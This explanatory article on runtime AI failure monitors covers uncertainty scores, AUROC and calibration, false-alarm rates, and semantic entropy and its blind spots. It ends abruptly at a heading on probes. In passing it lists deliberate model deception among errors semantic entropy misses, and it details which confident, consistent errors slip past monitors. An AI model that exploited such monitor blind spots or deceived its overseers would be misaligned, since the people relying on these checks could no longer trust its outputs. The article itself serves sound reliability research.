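# Detecting AI failures at runtime with uncertainty estimates and out-of-distribution monitors

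## What is a runtime failure signal, and how is its quality measured?

A runtime failure monitor scores an AI system's input, output or partial run while the system is operating, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. People build these monitors because learned systems often fail without visible signs. A language model writes false answers as fluently as true ones, and a robot arm can look normal a second before it drops a cup. In robot manipulation, a timely warning makes it possible to stop an unsafe action, replan, switch to a fallback or ask a person for help (Liu, Qing and colleagues, *ReAP*, 2026). The idea is older than current AI. The Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany (HPI, 2012) taught "online failure prediction" for ordinary computer systems, with the goal of identifying situations that will probably lead to a failure.

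### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A failure is an outcome that a stated check would mark wrong. For a factual question, the check usually compares the answer with a reference answer. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, uses a verifier, a function that takes the record of a whole run and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) counts a run as a failure if the robot has not completed its task within a fixed number of steps. Errors in the check affect any measure of a monitor's quality. For example, if a crude string comparison marks a correct answer wrong because of its wording, a monitor that raised no alarm on that answer is counted as having missed a failure.

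The monitor computes a score s, compares it with a threshold t, and raises an alarm if s ≥ t. An uncertainty score is meant to rise with the chance that the output is wrong. Confidence is meant to fall as that chance rises, so one minus the confidence can be used as an uncertainty score.

Some monitors combine two scores. Römer and colleagues measure how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and how widely its possible next actions are spread, and their monitor raises an alarm only if both scores are too high. Liu and colleagues' monitor raises an alarm if either of its two scores is too high. If the thresholds are fixed, requiring both scores to be high can only remove alarms compared with using one score alone, so there are fewer false alarms but more missed failures. Raising an alarm when either score is high has the opposite effect. Both groups also vary the threshold as a run progresses,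 because the scores drift even when nothing is going wrong.

### Detecting a failure and predicting one

A runtime monitor can detect a failure that is under way or complete, or predict one that has not yet happened. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes *Sentinel*, a robot monitor that, according to its developers, detects failures as they occur and is not meant to predict them. Römer and colleagues' monitor is meant to predict failures, and uses the observations and actions so far to guess how the whole run will end. Liu and colleagues do both, with one score for the scene in front of the camera and another for the scene that the robot's proposed action would produce.

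The difference matters because it affects what an operator can still do. *Dream2Discern* (2026), which deals with teams of language-model agents, argues that prediction is valuable because intervention is still possible. *FIRE* similarly notes that a trigger that fires late cannot prevent an irreversible action, such as deleting a file or spilling a liquid.

When a language model answers a single question, a failure score can be computed before or after it writes the answer. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, train a small classifier on the model's internal representation of the question, so a score is available before the model starts writing. Other scores need one or more finished answers, so they detect a mistake after the model has made it but before the user sees it, which is early enough for most purposes.

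Timing therefore needs its own measure. Liu and colleagues record the first alarm as a fraction of the run's length and count a missed failure as 1. Their main measure gives each failed run a credit of one minus that fraction, so an alarm 40% of the way through gets 0.6. It then averages the mean credit across all failed runs with the share of successful runs that had no false alarm. A monitor that always raises an alarm at the first step scores only 0.5, as does one that never raises an alarm. Researchers generally compute such figures on recorded runs in which nobody intervened, because once somebody acts on an alarm, they can no longer observe whether the run would have failed.

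### Noise and ignorance

Most of these scores are meant to measure uncertainty, which the literature divides into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives an example of each. Repeated measurements of a table with a ruler differ slightly, and taking more of them does not make the ruler less noisy. A classifier trained on pictures of a hundred dogs and one cat does badly on cats, but more cat pictures would help.

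The usual mathematics rests on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p it equals −Σ p log p. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 bet about 0.47 bits and a certainty 0. Given several models that all fit the training data, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, set out the standard split:

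entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + disagreement between the models

The average entropy of the models' individual predictions represents the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and the disagreement between models represents the epistemic part. For example, if two models each give "yes" a probability of one half on a yes-or-no question, their averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. The models agree completely, so the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If one model instead gives "yes" a probability of one and the other gives it zero, the averaged prediction and its entropy are the same, but the uncertainty is all epistemic. The averaged prediction alone is therefore not enough to tell these cases apart.

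The problem is worse for a deployed language model because it is a single model. Lin and colleagues point out that the disagreement term is then always zero, so the formula counts all the uncertainty as noise, even when the model simply lacks the fact. Using several models does not fully solve the problem. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty rose and fell together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

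The distinction between chance and lack of knowledge is also shaky. The uncertainty in a coin toss counts as chance until someone measures the coin's exact motion, and then it counts as a lack of knowledge. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that two common meanings of "epistemic" uncertainty, disagreement between plausible models and uncertainty that more training data would remove, don't always coincide. In Young's example, more data from the usual source never reduces the disagreement, but one observation from another source eliminates it.

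A mixed score can still be useful for deciding whether to trust an answer, since the reason for doubt may not matter for that decision. The reason does matter for choosing what to do next, because an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for a search or a referral to someone who knows. Neither kind of uncertainty covers errors that a model makes confidently and other models share, because these errors produce no spread and no disagreement.

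### What the monitor can read

Which scores are possible depends on access to the model. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three levels:

| Access | What the monitor can read | Typical scores |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | text only | stated confidence; agreement between repeated answers |
| Gray-box | text and token probabilities | probability of the answer as written |
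| White-box | text, probabilities and internal activations | probes, which are small classifiers trained on those activations |

A language model writes in word fragments called tokens, and at each position it computes a probability for every possible next token. Providers often withhold these probabilities. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, observe that many mainstream models are available only through interfaces that hide both probabilities and activations, and Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, name GPT as one of them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable model endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned token probabilities on request. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* reported that Google returned them only for the 20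 most likely tokens, that OpenAI had stopped returning them for its GPT-5 models, and that Anthropic had never returned them. White-box monitoring is therefore available to developers and to people who run a model on their own machines, while most other customers have to work from the text.

Similarly, some robot monitors need only camera images, while others need the internal representations of the robot's policy, the learned program that turns observations into actions.

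### Ranking, calibration and coverage

The most common measure of an uncertainty score's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting one half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Hayes and colleagues report 0.862 for a monitor that works from text alone, so a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one in about 86 of 100 random pairs.

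An AUROC depends heavily on which runs are compared. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites values of 0.941 and 0.799 for one agent monitor on two benchmarks, both computed after the fact from complete runs. It then raises the question of how much of such a figure would remain if only runs on the same task were compared. The answer may be very little. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task equally often, failing 10% of the time on the easy one and 90% on the hard one. A score that only identifies the task has an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, its AUROC is exactly 0.5, because it contains no information about which attempt is going wrong.

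Calibration is a separate property. A confidence is calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right. It can only be checked over a set of answers, never on one. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

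ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

A score of zero is ideal. Lin and colleagues warn that the score depends on the number of bins and where their edges lie, sometimes enough to change which method ranks best.

Ranking and calibration can part company completely, as five invented answers show.

| Answer | Right? | Confidence A | Confidence B |
|---|---|---|---|
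| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | yes | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 4 | no | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5 | no | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| **AUROC** | | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **ECE** (ten equal bins) | | 0.37 | 0 |

Confidence A is higher for every right answer than for any wrong one, but it averages 0.97 when only 60% of the answers are right. Confidence B is 0.6 for every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated but can't help the user decide which answers to doubt. A is much better for a monitor. A threshold between 0.96 and 0.97 separates right answers from wrong ones, and with some labeled examples an engineer can rescale A into calibrated probabilities without changing the order of the answers. Rescaling can't make B useful, because every answer would still get the same value. Yet B has the better Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (0.24 against 0.37, where lower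 is better), so choosing a monitor by a single overall score can lead to the wrong choice.

Many systems use selective prediction, answering when the uncertainty score is below a threshold and abstaining otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. With confidence A, answering everything gives 100% coverage and 40% risk. Dropping the least confident answer gives 80% coverage and 25% risk, and dropping the two least confident gives 60% coverage and no errors. The risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold, and a lower curve is better.

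The curve can show a weakness that is not visible in the AUROC. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Of these, 160 get a high uncertainty score, while the other 40 get a score of zero, as do all 800 right answers. The AUROC is 0.90, but even at the strictest threshold where the system answers anything, it gives 840 answers, 40 of them wrong. That is a risk of 4.8%, so no threshold works for a user who can tolerate only 1%. Phillips and colleagues found a similar cluster of zero scores in a real model when they scored it with semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning. They conclude that a strong AUROC does not guarantee reliable abstention when the error target is strict.

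### Rare failures

A monitor that ranks answers well can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a monitor flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so about 70% of its alarms are false.

The same monitor leaves 865 answers unflagged, and only 10 of them are wrong, so their error rate is 1.2% instead of the original 5%. Whether the monitor is worth using depends on how alarms are handled. If each alarm triggers a second automatic check, 95 false alarms may be acceptable, but if each one goes to a doctor or an engineer, people will soon stop reading them.

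The rarer failures are, the smaller the share of alarms that are real. With 5 wrong answers in 1,000 and the monitor unchanged, only about 4% of alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.4%. The AUROC does not reflect this, because it compares failures with successes without accounting for how many there are of each. Published tests tend to make monitors look better than they would in use, because failures are more common in the tests. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, the robot policies succeeded in between 48% and 80% of runs. A monitor on a product that fails once in 200 attempts would raise far more false alarms for each real one.

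Repeated checking has a similar effect. If the steps are independent, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per step will interrupt about 40% of successful 50-step runs. Römer and colleagues therefore set their thresholds using whole runs, so that a chosen share of successful runs stays below the threshold from start to finish.

### Shifted data and unfamiliar inputs

All these measures are computed on a test set. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or calibrate a system and the data it receives in use, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs is given drawings of them. After a shift, an AUROC measured on the old data, or a threshold set on it, may no longer apply.

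An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that differs from the data used to train the model or fit the monitor. Valdenegro-Toro separates near OOD inputs, which are easily confused with familiar ones, from far OOD inputs, which are easy to spot. An OOD input is not itself a failure, and Römer and colleagues note that a robot policy can often succeed in unfamiliar scenes.

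## How does semantic entropy detect made-up answers, and which errors does it miss?

Semantic entropy is an uncertainty score for language models. A monitor asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Later studies usually test the version described by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

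People often call any false output of a language model a hallucination. Farquhar and colleagues try to detect one kind, which they call confabulation. A confabulation is an arbitrary wrong answer, which changes when the model answers the same question again. Their example is a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Given the same prompt each time, the model sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly named KRAS G12D. A consistent error is a wrong answer that the model keeps giving. Asking again can expose a confabulation but not a consistent error, because a consistent error looks the same as a correct answer that the model gives every time.

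### From ten answers to one score

A language model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so one prompt can produce many answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers at temperature 1. They also sample one answer at temperature 0.1, where the model mostly picks the most likely token, and use that answer to judge whether the model is right or wrong.

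A second language model then sorts the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true while the other was false. Entailment depends on the question, because "Paris" alone states nothing, but in reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". The monitor compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Sorting ten answers takes from nine comparisons, if they all mean the same, to 45, if they all differ.

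The last step is to compute the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability of group c. In the "discrete" version, which needs only the text, it is simply the share of the answers that fall in the group. Suppose that six of ten answers to the sotorasib question name G12C, three name G12D and one names another protein. The score is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90 nats. A nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms, and 0.90 nats is about 1.3 bits. Other splits give other scores:

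| Group sizes among ten answers | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

The score depends only on the sizes of the groups. It would also be 0.90 if six answers had named the wrong variant, and ten identical answers score 0 whether they are right or wrong. Plain entropy instead counts each exact wording as a separate answer, so ten answers that all name G12C in different words score 2.30, as though the model were guessing.

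The full version of the method also uses token probabilities. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. To compensate, Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the tokens. They add up the resulting values within each group and rescale the totals to sum to 1. If two answers with the same meaning have values of 0.5 and 0.4, and a third with a different meaning has 0.3, the group totals are 0.9 and 0.3. These rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, giving an entropy of 0.56 nats. In the 2024 tests, the discrete version did about as well, which is useful because many providers withhold token probabilities.

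Measuring semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer, according to an estimate in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study. The post suggests that about five samples are enough. Semantic entropy probes are meant to avoid the extra computation by estimating the score from the model's activations on a single answer.

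### Longer texts

A biography makes many claims, and resampling it sentence by sentence does not work. One new sentence may describe the person's family and the next one the person's profession, so the meaning varies even if the model knows every fact. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn the text into short questions:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
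3. The original model answers each question three times, with the text that precedes the claim in its prompt.
4. The monitor computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

So each claim needs 18 new answers. If more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the question gets the maximum score.

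The test used biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. Of the 150 claims in the biographies, 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two simpler methods that ask GPT-4 whether a claim is true. It also gave higher accuracy on the remaining claims when up to a fifth of all claims were rejected. When more were rejected, one of the simpler methods was slightly more accurate. Most of the procedure's errors came from poorly targeted questions.

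### Results in 2024

For short answers, Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. They left out the reference passages that come with some of these questions, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. The averages over the 30 combinations of model and question set were:

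| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True): the model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The method needed no training, whereas the classifier got worse on kinds of questions it had not been trained on. Even so, when a correct answer was compared with an incorrect one, semantic entropy rated the correct one as more uncertain about one time in five.

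Some of those mistakes come from the grouping. Asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 correctly answered 1 October 1998, but some of its samples gave the full date and others only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the monitor put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. OATML describes the opposite mistake, on a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. The grouping step treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although only "brain" is right.

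Answers can also differ because the question has several right answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) cites a test question about the number of jurors in a criminal trial, for which 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all acceptable because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A high score on such a question reflects its ambiguity and is weak evidence of whether the model knows the subject.

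SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) also uses repeated answers, but instead of grouping them, it measures directly how well other samples agree with a response. Its variants count shared word sequences, compute the similarity of the texts, or ask a language model whether the texts are consistent. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) compared the last variant with semantic entropy on three open models and three question sets. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC in six of the nine cases. Both methods rely on false answers varying between samples.

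In their 2024 tests, Farquhar and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a failure, including consistent errors, so they treat 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the score detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must have been a main category of error, because semantic entropy beat a classifier that can detect other errors too. But the classifier may have lost for other reasons, such as too few training examples.

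### Errors that do not vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that vary across repeated samples from errors that stay the same. They sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's main answer. They measured how well various scores distinguish each kind of error from right answers, using four open models and two question sets. For errors that varied, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.82 and 0.92. For self-consistent errors it was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is close to guessing (0.5) and often worse. It can fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary more than these errors do.

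The test itself partly causes this collapse, because Tan and colleagues sorted the errors by the same kind of agreement that semantic entropy measures. The results for other scores are more informative. The AUROC of a score based on token probabilities fell from 0.65–0.86 on varying errors to 0.46–0.63 on consistent ones. Models therefore tend to assign high probability to the individual words of a repeated error too, which limits how much token probabilities can help detect it.

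Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. If that pattern holds, semantic entropy can detect a smaller share of errors as models improve.

Farquhar and colleagues stated this limit from the start, when they wrote in their paper that the method does not help if a model's outputs are systematically bad. In the University of Oxford's press release for the study, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." OATML lists the cases it will miss: a model that has learned false facts or a wrong way of reasoning, a model whose training does not suit a new setting, and deliberate deception. Missing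 a consistent error is therefore no evidence against the 2024 claims. It is still a problem for anyone who uses semantic entropy as a general failure monitor, and its seriousness depends on how common such errors are.

### How often all the answers agree

Estimates of how often a model gives the same made-up answer in every sample differ widely. Li and colleagues found that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave identical outputs in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Pawar and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven datasets. Among questions that led to hallucinations, the share whose samples all fell into a single group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on a set of synthetic financial texts. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62, depending on the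 dataset.

Much of the difference comes from what counts as the same answer. Li and colleagues counted only identical outputs, so their 12% leaves out errors that the model repeats in other words. Pawar and colleagues converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped answers with similar embeddings instead of testing for entailment. Two answers that differ by one digit can have almost the same embedding, although they cannot both be true.

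The results for GPT-5.4 suggest that this grouping discarded useful information. On the financial texts, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.492, while a score that used the same similarities without grouping the answers reached 0.750. On reading amounts from handwritten cheques, the figures were 0.500 and 0.774. Many of the answers must therefore have differed in ways that the grouping ignored, so the 99% overstates how often the model repeated exactly the same error.

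*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) shows how much the grouping method matters. Liu took ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into a single group for 40% of the questions when Liu grouped them by shared word pairs, and for 79% when Liu used embeddings. Both figures include questions that the model answered correctly.

The number of samples matters too. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time. The chance that ten independent samples all give that answer is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the error will usually score zero. Taking more samples helps only a little, because one different answer in 50 gives a score of 0.10 nats, and a correct answer can easily score the same if one sample is wrong.

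### Why models repeat themselves

Part of the cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Liu compared two versions of Qwen3-14B. The base model, trained only to predict text, gave a single group of answers on 1.0% of the questions, while the version trained to follow instructions did so on 28.5%. Liu also found that the average entropy of the model's token choices fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after training on example answers, and to 0.776 after training on preferences between pairs of answers. Most users only deal with models that have had this extra training.

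Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, without changing their weights, and took eight answers to each of 1,171 problems. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if a model gives five wrong answers, three of one value and two of another, four of the ten possible pairs match, so the chance is 0.4.

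With reasoning on, a model's wrong answers matched each other more often in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. The median increase in the match rate was 0.13. On a set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's rate rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The pattern held when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning on and at least twice with it off.

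Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14%. A reasoning model therefore fails less often, but when it fails, asking again is less likely to reveal the error. Althoubi counted matching answers and did not compare the AUROC of semantic entropy with and without reasoning, so the effect on a monitor could be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

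In long texts, one false statement can lead to another. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had a language model with web search check the claims in long answers from Qwen3 models. A claim that followed a false claim was more likely to be false than one that followed a true claim, by a factor of 1.08 in the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 1.71 in the one with 8 billion. Chakrabarti attributes this to the model building on what it has made up. Its uncertainty about the next token rises at the first false claim and drops back within about one token, while a larger model's predictions for the same text continue to differ from its own.

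Chakrabarti then tested whether semantic entropy misses these follow-on errors. The average score was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a text. Follow-on errors were also nearly four times as common as first errors. The paper's main argument is that larger models have more of this problem. Some of its other measurements cover models with up to 32 billion parameters, but the semantic entropy test stops at 8 billion, and up to that size the gap in average score between first and follow-on errors stayed at about 0.1 nats.

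The test is also weaker evidence that semantic entropy misses errors than it first appears. It compares false claims only with other false claims, but a lower score for false claims harms detection only if the scores of true claims don't fall as well. Chakrabarti also computed the entropy from whether each of 25 other answers supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. If none of the 25 mentions an invented detail, they all count as "neither" and the score is zero. A low score can therefore mean that the other answers didn't address the subject.

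### Proposed repairs

Raising the temperature, the simplest way to make answers vary more, does not reliably improve detection. The repetition that Liu measured persisted at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.5. Pawar and colleagues tested a monitor that combines semantic entropy with token probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2 increased its AUROC from 0.634 to 0.706 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but lowered it from 0.700 to 0.461 on AmbigQA.

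Another approach is to add token probabilities, since a model can give the same answer ten times without being equally sure of every word. Pawar and colleagues tested several ways of doing this:

- *TopK* adds two numbers: the average entropy over the likeliest candidates for each token, and the variance of the model's average log-probability from one answer to the next.
- *CoCoA*, from earlier work, multiplies the token-level uncertainty of one answer by its average dissimilarity to the other samples.
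- *Gated* uses semantic entropy when there are two or more groups, and switches to a classifier trained on token probabilities when there is only one.
- *Stacked* trains one classifier on both kinds of information for every question.

The table gives the AUROC for GPT-5.4. "Ungrouped similarity" is the score that uses the similarities between answers without sorting them into groups.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Ungrouped similarity | TopK | CoCoA | Stacked |
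|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.580 | 0.714 |
| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.629 |
| Financial texts | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.694 | 0.630 |
| HotpotQA | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.681 | 0.720 |
| SQuAD | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.621 | 0.660 |
| Long documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 | 0.625 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.808 |

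The largest gains are on datasets where semantic entropy was no better than guessing, but no method is best on every dataset. On each one, the best method's confidence interval overlaps that of at least one other method, and the long-document set has only 30 questions. Across all models and datasets, Stacked came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 comparisons and was within 0.05 of the best method in 20. Unlike the original method, it needs labeled examples of right and wrong answers to the same kind of question.

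Token probabilities also miss some of the errors that semantic entropy misses. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of hallucinations whose samples formed a single group had a lower TopK score than the median answer without a hallucination. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that models often assign high probability to the words of a repeated error. TopK is also limited by access to token probabilities. In these tests, GPT-5.4 returned a probability only for the token it chose, which reduces the entropy part of TopK to zero and leaves only the variance.

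Li and colleagues tried changing the model instead of the monitor. In one method, they trained the model on several differently worded correct answers to each question. In the other, they trained it to prefer a varied list of equivalent answers to a repetitive one. Both methods encourage varied wording with the same meaning. The hope is that the model's answers will then differ only in wording when it has learned the answer, and also in meaning when it is guessing.

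The results partly support this. For LLaMA3-8B, the best version raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.778 to 0.816 on trivia questions and from 0.676 to 0.752 on questions from Google searches. Li and colleagues also set a threshold at which 80% of correct answers raise no alarm. At that threshold, the share of hallucinations that went undetected fell after the first kind of training from 33.7% to 19.0% on the Google questions and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD.

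But ordinary training on single answers produced some of the same gains. On the Google questions, it raised LLaMA3-8B's AUROC to 0.745, close to the best result. Training on varied answers could also make the model less accurate. LLaMA3-8B's share of right answers on the trivia questions fell from 69% to 61%, which complicates the comparison because the new mistakes may simply be easy to detect. Training on preferences kept accuracy at 69.5% and gave the highest AUROC on those questions. Both methods are available only to someone who can retrain the model.

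### A second meaning of "confabulation"

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the term "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense. They rephrase the question, change the instructions and vary the sampling settings to see whether the model can be brought to give the right answer. If the model is wrong every time and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". Yarin Gal also co-wrote the 2024 study.

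The sotorasib answers, which were sometimes right, are confabulations in the 2024 scheme and semantic illusions in the 2026 scheme. If a model repeats a popular misconception however the question is phrased, that is a consistent error in the 2024 scheme and a confabulation in the 2026 scheme. If a model invents a different wrong answer every time, its answers are confabulations in both schemes.

Rephrasing the question between samples might expose some errors that repeat under a fixed prompt, an extension that Farquhar and colleagues had also proposed. With ten variants of each question, Kim and colleagues found that 62% of the wrong answers from two open models were semantic illusions, and only 36% persisted under every variant. However, they used the variants only to label errors, not to compute a detection score, and the methods they tested included SelfCheckGPT but not semantic entropy.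 A single right answer among ten variants would also raise the entropy only slightly.

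## Can a model's probabilities, words or activations show that it is wrong?

Computing semantic entropy requires several answers to the same question, but a monitor can also score a single answer. It can use the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the model's reply when asked about the answer, or the model's internal activations. Most of these scores take less computation than resampling. Because they don't depend on answers varying, they could in principle also catch errors that the model makes consistently.

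### Token probabilities

The simplest score measures how improbable the model found the words it wrote. For an answer of T tokens:

average surprise = −(1/T) Σ ln p(token | everything before it)

perplexity = exp(average surprise)

Perplexity is 1 if every token has a probability of 1, and it rises as the probabilities fall. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the average surprise is 0.34 and the perplexity is 1.41. Average surprise and perplexity rank answers in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. The model already computes these probabilities when it writes, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

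A high perplexity does not always mean uncertainty about the facts, because a model may split its probability between two ways of phrasing the same answer. Averaging over tokens can also hide uncertainty about a fact. Suppose the important fact in a 20-token sentence is a year, and the model gives the decisive token of that year a probability of 0.1 and every other token a probability of 0.99. The perplexity is only 1.13, lower than for the three-token answer above, even though the model was nearly guessing the year.

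The lowest token probability in the answer avoids this dilution. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) used it to predict which mathematics problems Qwen3-4B could solve. The paper reports macro-F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, averaged across the solvable and unsolvable groups (1 is perfect). The lowest token probability in one answer reached 0.76, about the same as semantic entropy with five answers (0.75) and slightly below agreement among five answers (0.78). The paper counted a problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded, which is slightly different from asking whether a particular answer is right.

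Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, compute the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each position in an answer. They then compare the answer's average and maximum entropy with token entropies from known good answers. If the average is higher than 70% of those reference entropies and the maximum is higher than 99%, the score is √(0.70 × 0.99), or 0.83.

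The new score improves only slightly on perplexity. Across eight question sets, its average AUROC was 0.665 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.660 for perplexity, and 0.678 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.674. Its reference values came from the same answers it was tested on, which can only have helped it. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable baseline for more elaborate methods.

### Asking the model about its own answer

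P(True), a method from 2022, is the probability that a model gives to "true" when asked to judge its own answer. The uncertainty score is one minus that probability. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of detection methods, prompts the model to act as a strict teacher and end its reply with "Correct" or "Incorrect". The judgment takes one extra call and about 68 tokens. If the token probabilities are hidden, only the verdict is available, so the score can take just two values.

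A monitor can get a model's stated confidence from text alone, by asking for a number or by converting phrases such as "almost certain" into numbers. In *OpenHalDet*, the model sees its answer again and replies with a number from 0 to 1, which takes about three tokens. The score is one minus that number, or 0.5 if the reply contains no usable number. The main weakness is that many answers may get the same value. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B was 0.500, as it would be if the model had given the same number every time.

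Training can improve such self-assessments, but only for someone who is able to retrain the model. Yang and colleagues had models decide, before answering, whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger system. Without special training, Qwen3-4B's decisions had a macro-F1 of 0.51 on mathematics. Reinforcement learning that rewarded decisions matching the model's measured ability and penalized the others raised this to 0.80 without harming its problem-solving. Training it instead to imitate the correct decisions lowered macro-F1 to 0.41, and the model kept only 13% of its problem-solving performance.

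### Training a probe

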